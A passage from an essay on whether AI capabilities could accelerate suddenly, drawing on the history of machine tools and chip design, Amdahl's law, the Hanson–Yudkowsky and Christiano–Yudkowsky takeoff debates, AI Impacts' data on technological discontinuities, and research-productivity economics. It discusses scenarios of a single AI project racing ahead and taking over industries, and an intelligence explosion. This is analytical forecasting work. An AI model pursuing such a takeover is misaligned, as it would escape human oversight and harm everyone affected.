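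Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a way of making flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy. Two metal plates can match each other without being flat, if one bulges where the other is hollow. But if three plates match one another in every pairing, all three must be flat. A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs it against another, scrapes off the high spots that pick up the dye, and keeps cycling through the three pairs.

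Screws also magnify small distances, which lets engineers find errors they can't see. Maudslay's bench micrometer had a screw with 100 threads to the inch and a dial with 100 divisions, so turning the dial by one division moved the jaw a ten-thousandth of an inch. In the 1850s Whitworth built a measuring machine with a screw of 20 threads to the inch, a 200-tooth wheel and a second wheel with 250 divisions. Turning the second wheel by one division moved the screw 1/(20 × 200 × 250) of an inch, or one millionth. Better screws made better measuring instruments, which revealed the remaining errors in screws.

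| Date | Object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1775 | Watt's hammered cylinder, six feet wide | 1/2 inch |
| About 1775 | Cylinder from Wilkinson's boring mill | 1/20 inch |
| 1785 | Honoré Blanc's musket-lock parts, filed by hand to fit gauges | 1/1,000 inch |
| 1820s | John Hall's rifle parts, cut by machine | about 1/1,250 inch |
| 1850s | Work done to Whitworth's gauges | 1/10,000 inch |
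| 2020s | Alignment of layers on a computer chip | about 1/25,000,000 inch (one nanometre) |

The objects in the table are very different, so it isn't a smooth series. A twentieth of an inch on a six-foot cylinder is one part in about 1,400, about the same proportional accuracy as a thousandth of an inch on a small lock part. From Wilkinson's cylinders to today's chip-making machines, accuracy doubled about every 12 years, or every 14 after adjusting for the size of the object. The total improvement over 250 years was large, but the pace was not explosive.

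### Cheaper rifles, and where the skill went

Blanc, a Paris gunsmith, took 25 musket locks apart in front of French officials in 1785, mixed up the pieces, and put together 25 working locks. Four decades later Hall, at the US Army's Harpers Ferry Armory, was making parts that were only slightly more accurate. The big change was that boys aged twelve to fifteen could make them by running Hall's machines. Hall boasted that one boy could do more work than ten men with files.

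That tenfold saving did not apply to building the machines themselves. If it had, the loop would have been very strong. Brand reports that Hall employed as many mechanics to work on the machines as operators to run them. The machines took over much of the skilled work of making rifles, but making better machines still depended on people who had spent years learning how. Hall also needed 63 gauges in three sets, one for the workers, one for the inspectors, and a master set for checking the other two. One historian whom Brand quotes estimates that the government spent more than two million dollars developing uniform standards over about forty years.

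The knowledge then spread, as the Army let private gunmakers copy its methods without paying royalties and trained mechanics moved freely between armouries and factories. Maudslay's workshop had a similar influence in Britain. He trained his employees to work with great accuracy, according to Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*.

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963) found that machine-tool makers carried techniques learned in one industry to others. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles are different products, but making them involves many of the same operations, such as drilling, milling and grinding. He traces some of these transfers in his notes. Sewing-machine makers had taken up drop forging, which shapes hot metal between dies, by 1856. Albert Pope built his first Columbia bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine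 factory in 1878. Lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs later cut crankpins for locomotives. After 1900 the car industry became the machine-tool makers' largest customer, buying 25 to 30% of their output.

This spread strengthened the loop for the economy as a whole, because a solution that bicycle makers had paid for could help locomotive builders, but it weakened the loop for any single firm, since competitors could soon buy the same machine. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing, including the idea of a pool of knowledge that builds up among competing suppliers.

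### Chips that help to design chips

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. A modern chip has billions, too many to lay out by hand, so engineers describe in code what the chip should do. Software translates the code into logic gates, chooses a place for each gate, and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the result to find mistakes and identify the slowest paths, which limit the chip's speed. Computers built with the new chip can then run larger simulations for its successor.

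Chip designers therefore couldn't work without computers. That tells us little about how much faster they would work with better ones.

In both loops, the tools sped up some steps, but the pace of the others depended on people, capital and testing. Training a mechanic took years in Hall's time. Today, even if software finishes a chip design overnight, the first chips typically take about three months to pass through a factory. A leading factory costs well over $10 billion and takes years to build.

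The steps that a computer can't help with limit how much it can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 days and a computer can help with half of the work. If the computer does that half ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days. If it does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 50.5 days. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave 50 days of other work, so the project can be at most twice as fast.

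This is *Amdahl's law*, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about the limits of using many processors at once. If a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This ceiling is 2 when the tool helps with half of the work, 10 when it helps with 90%, and 100 when it helps with 99%.

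The same limit applies to a loop in which tools help make better tools. If better chips speed up only half of the work of designing and making chips, they can at most double the pace of progress, which is the kind of "growth spurt" that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The pace can exceed that limit only if the tools take over more of the work. They have kept doing so. Machine tools took over holding the cutter, and computers later took over routing the wires on chips. This helps explain why these loops produced such long periods of improvement. But each extension required new inventions, and until recently people made nearly all of them.

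### Engelbart's mouse and Intel's computers

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another. It will keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that sets of tools that improve one another are common, and that their bursts of rapid progress usually end quickly.

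Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed to have everything UberTool would need, including a head start of many years, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson argues that a few more key insights would not have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why, if UberTool was implausible, anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do better.

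Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to test the idea. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the mental work of writing goes into fighting with a typewriter. Then a word processor he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive, because it doesn't help with the hard part, thinking of what to write. Engelbart's team also took nearly all of its technology from outside. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5%.

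Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers make office workers only 10% more productive than they were with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that general productivity is the wrong measure, and that what matters is how much of the gain goes into making better tools, which are then used to make even better ones. He granted that Engelbart had succeeded in the sense that his mouse spread across the world, but said its benefits had blended into ordinary economic growth.

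In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky responded to a reader who had argued that chip design was already self-improving because chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers having to use computers from 1998, or receiving sealed computers from 2018, and guessed that neither would change much. Computing power might double every 19 months with the old machines and every 17 with the new ones, instead of every 18. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and invited correction.

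A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, disagreed. He said engineers depended on realistic simulations to find the slow paths in a chip, and computing power usually limited how good those simulations were. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle could run hundreds of times faster. But manufacturing processes limit how many transistors fit on a chip, he said, and developing new ones requires a lot of physical experiment, much of which would not speed up. He thought Intel would probably use the extra computing power to try more radical designs.

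Amdahl's law shows why the two halves of Yudkowsky's test could give very different results. If an 18-month cycle consists of 17 months of other work and one month of waiting for computers, the effect of faster or slower machines is easy to calculate. Ten years of progress at the usual rate makes computers about 100 times faster. With the 2018 machines, the month of waiting shrinks to a few hours and the cycle takes 17 months, as Yudkowsky guessed. With the 1998 machines, the waiting grows to 100 months and the cycle takes almost ten years. Intel would reduce the delay by buying more computers and running cruder simulations, although Jed warned that spreading this kind of software over many processors was difficult. Still, taking a tool away can be disastrous even when improving it further would hardly help, and a runaway loop depends on the effect of further improvement.

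Yudkowsky contrasted this with an unrealistic case in which the engineers, and the rest of the economy, are simulations that run on the chips they make. After six doublings in chip speed, everything would run 64 times faster, including research. Each doubling would halve the time to the next, as in Solomonoff's model. The effect is this strong because the simulation includes everyone and everything that chip-making needs, so no step stays at its old speed. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

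Towards the end of the debate, Hanson argued that dozens of factors usually influence one another's growth, and that the result is nearly always exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A modeller who picks two factors that speed each other up, and ignores diminishing returns, can easily get growth to infinity. He accepted that an AI industry with many competing developers might grow very quickly. He mainly doubted that one project could get far ahead of the others, which he thought would take a long series of powerful insights into how to build AI. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

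Engelbart's failure seems to be good evidence for Hanson's claim that a small team with better tools rarely gets ahead of everyone else, but it is much weaker evidence about AI takeoff in general. Both men agreed that Engelbart's tools had done little to speed up his own team's work, so the case can't show what happens when a tool takes over most of the inventing.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

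In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later restated the question in terms of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much more intelligence an AI gains for the next round when it uses its intelligence to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

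When k is below 1, the gains add up to a limited total. For example, suppose an AI makes itself 20% better, and each gain leads to another one-fifth as large. The gains of 20%, 4%, 0.8% and so on never add up to more than 25%. When k is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and the process continues until something else stops it.

The time each round takes also matters. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve mainly by rewriting its software or running on more existing computers, since waiting for new chip factories would be far slower. By 2013 he no longer thought faster chips would matter much in an intelligence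 explosion.

This k is related to r, the returns to research effort, but is a different quantity. If k stays constant at slightly above 1 and the rounds are equally long, growth is steady and exponential, as it is at r = 1 when AI does all the research. Growth accelerates only if k rises or the rounds get shorter.

Yudkowsky pointed out that Intel had invested exponentially more money and researchers' time in each generation of chips, but the chips' computing power had doubled faster than the investment. By this measure r is above 1, though the result depends on whose research one counts. He also argued that we shouldn't expect a trend set by human engineers to continue unchanged once AIs take over the work. Chips would have to become much harder to improve at exactly that moment to cancel out the benefit of faster researchers, and he saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

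Hanson preferred to rely on trends and concepts that had already worked in familiar cases, because it is easy to invent new theories about the distant future. Yudkowsky accepted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but complained that people who extrapolate from past cases choose different cases and get different answers. For example, one person compares AI to farming and another to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Both seem to have a point, because we can use Amdahl's law to explain why the old loops stayed weak, but not to predict how much of AI research AIs will be able to do.

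His other main evidence came from human evolution. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, lived from about four million years ago. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. If each gain in intelligence took ten times as much work as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the one before it, but it took about as long or a little less. Natural selection is a slow, blind process that did not improve as hominids became cleverer. Yudkowsky concluded that minds able to redesign themselves should progress much faster.

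However, selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over this period, for instance because clever hominids increasingly had to outwit one another. Like adding more researchers, this could hide diminishing returns, though Yudkowsky thought it could only hide them to a limited extent. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% reproductive advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading to a whole population, and would need about 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. Mutations that helped much less would rarely have spread, so the benefit of each successful mutation can't have become tiny.

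But this argument is about the number of offspring, which may rise by more than intelligence does. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if people chose the wittiest mates, even a slightly better brain could lead to many more offspring. There is also no agreed scale on which the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* is as large as the step from *Homo erectus* to us. The fossil record is some evidence against the view that every improvement to a mind takes exponentially more work, but it is too coarse to estimate k.

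## Sudden jumps in technological trends and what they say about AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky each had historical examples that suited his view, but neither could show that his examples were typical. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, tried to do better by collecting many cases and measuring them all the same way. One of the researchers summarised the results (Grace, 2020).

The group looked for discontinuities. A fast takeoff doesn't require one, but a discontinuity near human-level AI would give people less warning and make it easier for one developer to get far ahead of everyone else.

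### How to measure a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each technology they then needed a measure with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, this could be the weight of cotton one worker cleans in a day or the cost of cleaning it. They left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They ended up with 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. (Grace's post says 37 at the start and 38 in its summary.)

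They expressed the size of each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If a trend stalls for a century and then catches up all at once, the jump is zero.

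AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Many jumps are not robust because the earlier data are too sparse or erratic to extrapolate. For example, two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each count as a jump of over a thousand years, but perhaps only because nobody recorded the gins that came before them.

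The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends as much on how slow that progress was as on how big the new step is. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, or one doubling every 500 years. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years.

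### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced large, robust jumps. The sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

| Date | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
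| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
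| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year, and about 14% of its total progress came from these jumps. Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear jumps.

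Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a jump of some kind. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump is evidence that more fast progress will follow. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap is probably automatic, since when a trend suddenly speeds up, its next record will often be years ahead of what the old trend predicted.

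Several of the ten events had little practical importance. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Germans used the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, since its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The 1858 telegraph cable failed within weeks. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words.

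The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on the curve one fits. AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is either linear or exponential, but the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. That growth did not continue, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

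### Four jumps and their mechanisms

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. That year two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner.

The Atlantic record jumped when aircraft gained enough range to cross the ocean, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' *Flyer* of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, which the record liner averaged by 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft became much faster over the next 16 years, but none of that progress affected the Atlantic record until the day one of them flew the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, when all of it showed up at once. AI Impacts also looked at the airspeed record from 1903 to 1976 and found only one jump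 of more than ten years, in 1956.

The intercontinental missile also had to reach a certain range, which determined its speed. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it has to start faster to land farther away. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is gravitational acceleration. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, or √(gR/2), which is about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing. The Lockheed Constellation, a propeller airliner, had set a record of 288 knots in 1945.

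No missile could therefore have crossed the Atlantic without breaking the speed record by a huge margin. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. Grace points out that someone following rockets could have predicted this jump. Germany's V-2 was already far faster than any aircraft in 1944, but could fly only about 200 miles.

Nuclear weapons had several unusual features, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the sudden jump in explosive power. They release energy from atomic nuclei, which store far more energy than the chemical bonds in TNT. They need a chain reaction, which dies out unless there is enough material in one place. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, when the prospect of war made a bomb worth pursuing on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

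The spending can't explain the whole jump. The new bombs were about 2,250 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. If r, the returns to research effort, had been 1 or less, cumulative research would have had to rise at least 2,250-fold. All earlier research on explosives would then have cost at most about $10 million in 2018 dollars, which is implausibly little. In addition, most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories rather than research. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than conventional explosives for the same amount of destruction.

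The 1987 superconductor came from a new class of materials. The first known superconductor, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C), and by the 1950s physicists had a successful theory that seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around that temperature. The discovery greatly surprised theorists but raised the record only modestly, and Grace does not count it as a robust jump. Within a year, other researchers testing similar ceramics had found one that works above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record had reached about 125 kelvin.

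The jump in superconductors looks more like Mokyr's widening base of knowledge than like aircraft reaching the range to cross an ocean. The 1986 discovery opened up a large set of untried materials, and the big jump was among the first results from testing them. It was also much harder to foresee than the advance in aircraft, because the best theory of superconductors in 1985 was misleading, whereas an observer in 1915 could have plotted the speed and range of aircraft.

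### Famous inventions that made no clear jump

AI Impacts estimates that Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, reputed to have transformed the American South, put the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. The data are too poor for this estimate to be robust. Gins had been improving quickly before Whitney's. American cotton production was growing as fast before his gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years afterward.

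Penicillin was an important treatment for syphilis, but American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before it could have been in wide use. The existing arsenic-based drug seems to have worked about as well when patients took it. Penicillin was mainly better because it was far less unpleasant, so more patients took it. Grace thinks a measure that included the suffering caused by treatment might show the improvement better. But that measure would already have been improving quickly, since mercury had been a usual treatment not long before.

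The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend had only two years of earlier data. Chess and image recognition were the only AI trends in the study, so it provides little direct evidence about AI.

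The three cases suggest that an invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Often others had already been improving the technology quickly, and the famous version continued that trend.

### How far the numbers carry over

The 32% figure is too high for technology in general because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. Grace treats it as an upper bound at best.

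The number of jumps also depends heavily on the choice of measure. AI Impacts distinguishes features, such as the size of a ship, from performance at the main task and from overall value after costs. The 16 trends that tracked a feature averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Only three trends measured overall value. None had a jump, but their data were so poor that the researchers could have missed one. Four of the ten large events also came from the closely related records for crossing the Atlantic.

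Both of these problems make jumps look more common than they are. Measuring jumps in years of progress has the opposite effect in a fast-moving field. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a ten-year jump would mean 15 halvings at once, cutting the computing power needed by a factor of about 33,000. If a company made its training a thousand times more efficient overnight, most people would be alarmed, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity.

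How likely a large jump seems also depends on whether one counts by years or by progress. A 0.1% chance per year implies only about a 1% chance over a decade, which makes a jump look negligible. But if AI makes several decades' worth of ordinary progress in that time, the more relevant figure may be the 14% of progress that came in large jumps. Neither number is a good estimate for AI, given how the researchers chose the trends.

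### Weak first versions

Korzekwa finds that first versions are often weak but soon improve, even for some technologies that jumped centuries ahead of the previous trend. Alcock and Brown's first nonstop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient. Korzekwa's explanation is that people trying to do something for the first time give up everything else to achieve it. For example, designers who need a bomber to cross an ocean sacrifice its ability to carry bombs for more range.

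The first version therefore leaves many easy improvements for later, which may be why progress often speeds up afterwards. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years until 1945, and about every six months for 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Computer hardware is an exception, since it improved at a very steady pace through several changes in the underlying technology.

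Korzekwa also writes that major advances tend to follow a period of rapid but less famous progress. For example, steamships cut crossing times by a factor of four in the century that also produced the telegraph cable and the transatlantic flight. He adds that experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody does it. Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

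The nuclear bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern of new technologies having weak first versions. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret, and with very little uranium or plutonium to spare, so its scientists solved many practical problems before testing anything. Korzekwa concludes that a multi-billion-dollar state project could likewise make the first version of a new AI capability dangerous. AI companies now spend on that scale, although they usually release many intermediate versions.

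### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that powerful AI will arrive gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and if the technology is very valuable, the worse version is still worth a lot. So if many people are competing to build the technology, someone will build the worse version first. Christiano predicted that world economic output would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

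In a 2021 online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the essay point by point. Yudkowsky agreed that a technology nearly always has earlier versions but denied that they have almost as much effect as the later one. He said the Wright brothers built prototypes before the *Flyer*, but not ones that flew 80% slower. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. A reactor in which each fission causes 0.999 others is nearly identical to one in which it causes 1.001, but the reaction keeps growing only in the second.

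Progress can also be smooth on a measure that nobody is watching. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose intelligence, on a scale like IQ, triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Yudkowsky's favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Astral Codex Ten notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so a small change could make them much better at science. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should already have found any small change with such a large benefit.

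AI Impacts' data give Christiano some support, since features that were not the main point of a technology jumped far more often. But heavy effort does not guarantee smooth progress. Shipping companies had competed for the Atlantic speed record for decades before the 1919 flight, and armies had wanted more powerful explosives for centuries before the atomic bomb. Christiano could fairly answer that the flight changed very little for passengers, who got a regular aeroplane service only in 1939, so the value of air travel improved much more gradually than its speed. The atomic bomb is harder to explain this way, because it destroyed cities within weeks of its first test.

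They also disagreed about Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo broke the trend in 2016, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it contained little innovation over earlier AI. Christiano thought the break mostly reflected a large company putting a big team on a problem that had previously attracted little money. He expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time AI can transform the economy, leaving no such neglected problems.

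The most important disagreement was about how AI overtakes human researchers. Christiano expected AI to overtake them when it contributes about as much to progress as they do. At that point AI might double the pace of research in about a year, then again in six months, then in three. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when it should have passed them while improving much more slowly.

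Aircraft were faster than ships for years before they took the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they lacked the range to cross it. When they finally could, the record jumped. If nothing keeps a new method out, it takes over as soon as it matches the old one, and the record starts to rise more steeply without jumping. Christiano's argument therefore depends on whether AI research has a similar barrier. One possible barrier is the inability to finish a project without help. An AI that needs a person to fix its mistakes every few hours could become extremely fast at individual tasks without speeding up whole projects much, then speed them up a great deal once it no longer needs the person. Christiano himself thought a sudden takeoff very likely in one such case, where people refused to use AI for AI research and later changed their minds. Researchers adopted AI tools early, which makes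 that route less likely.

Yudkowsky and Christiano made some predictions about coding assistants soon after OpenAI released Codex, an early AI programmer. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it almost useless and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". Assistants have since improved through many releases, much as Christiano described. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had said he was more confident in his predictions about a later stage.

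### A safety plan that relies on smooth progress

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and don't have to prepare now for arbitrarily powerful ones. Progress can be smooth relative to these inputs and still be sudden in calendar time. If AI took over AI research, capabilities might jump within a short time, but this would still count as continuous because research effort would have jumped too. The paper concludes that safety work would then need a similar amount of help from AI.

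The paper gives a reason to expect few jumps in any field that attracts thousands of researchers. Their work divides into many smaller problems. When the final result depends on all of them, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. When one solution can substitute for another, good and bad luck on the separate problems tends to average out. The paper cites Grace for the claim that jumps are rare in practice.

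The paper also looks at AI systems. Researchers can predict scores on broad tests to within about 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times as much computing power. The paper found only a few cases where performance on a single task went from chance to above 90% in one step. One was GPT-3 on mathematical word problems, and that step involved more than ten times as much computing power.

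The paper considers thresholds the most convincing reason to expect a jump, but dismisses them fairly quickly. It argues that other technologies have thresholds too and jumps are still rare, so crossing one will probably have little effect. This doesn't follow. At least five of AI Impacts' ten largest jumps involved crossing a threshold, if we include the two telegraph cables, which were useless until they reached the other side. We would need to know how often crossing a threshold leads to a jump, and AI Impacts didn't count the thresholds that were crossed without one, such as when early furnaces got hot enough to make cast iron.

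The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more tentative. It considers sudden, large improvements in AI algorithms rare but possible, and describes the evidence as highly limited. It adds that even a conceptual breakthrough might take years to have much effect, because some new methods help only at large scale and developers have to adapt them to existing hardware.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that AI is a special case and finds none of them convincing, but leaves the question open. One argument is that human-level AI might be the first entry on a new measure. AI Impacts leaves such cases out of its base rate because every measure has a first entry. For example, the first scooter raised the number of scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts argues that any new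 ability that matters should also cause a jump on an older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. It treats an intelligence explosion separately because each step might be only slightly faster than the last.

### Choosing the comparison

Astral Codex Ten calls much of this dispute "reference class tennis", with each side answering one analogy with another. Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aircraft, while Christiano compares it to the Industrial Revolution, chess programs and ships. Ships are an odd example of smooth progress, because AI Impacts counted eleven jumps in British warship tonnage when it assumed exponential growth, though it found none when it fitted a curve that ran to infinity.

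Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that debates about whether AI will transform society rest mainly on rival readings of history, which technical knowledge of AI can't settle. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Both sides, they say, must take a position on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. If it does, the result is a "singularity" of ever faster progress. If the two advance equally fast, growth is steady, and if the obstacles outpace innovation, growth stagnates.

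Forecasters have sometimes treated a curve fitted to past data as if it were a law. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted American internet use to a curve that levels off and expected it to settle at around 72%, but it is now above 90%.

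Fisher and Severini seem right that a list of past inventions can't settle the matter, since people can choose what goes on it. They are less convincing when they say that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. Whether innovation outpaces its obstacles is close to the question of how large r is. Researchers can estimate r for a particular technology and period from records of research spending and of how much the technology improved.

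## Falling research productivity in chips, crops and medicines

The best-known attempt to make such estimates is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with progress in computer chips, crops, medicines, companies and the whole American economy. In nearly every case, research effort rose steeply while progress held steady or slowed. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look".

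Whether falling research productivity would prevent a fast takeoff depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimated value of r is about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1, and about 0.3 for the American economy, far below it.

### Counting researchers

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published an influential model in which a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a steady percentage forever, and more researchers make it grow faster. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but growth had not risen anywhere near fivefold. In *Draft for comment*, an essay on this debate, Jason Crawford quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's illustration that if growth had kept pace with a 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930, it would be about 50%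 a year. In that case, someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018.

Romer's defenders could argue that a bigger economy makes more kinds of products, so five times as many researchers might be working on five times as many products, with no more effort going into each. Economy-wide totals can't rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues looked at single products.

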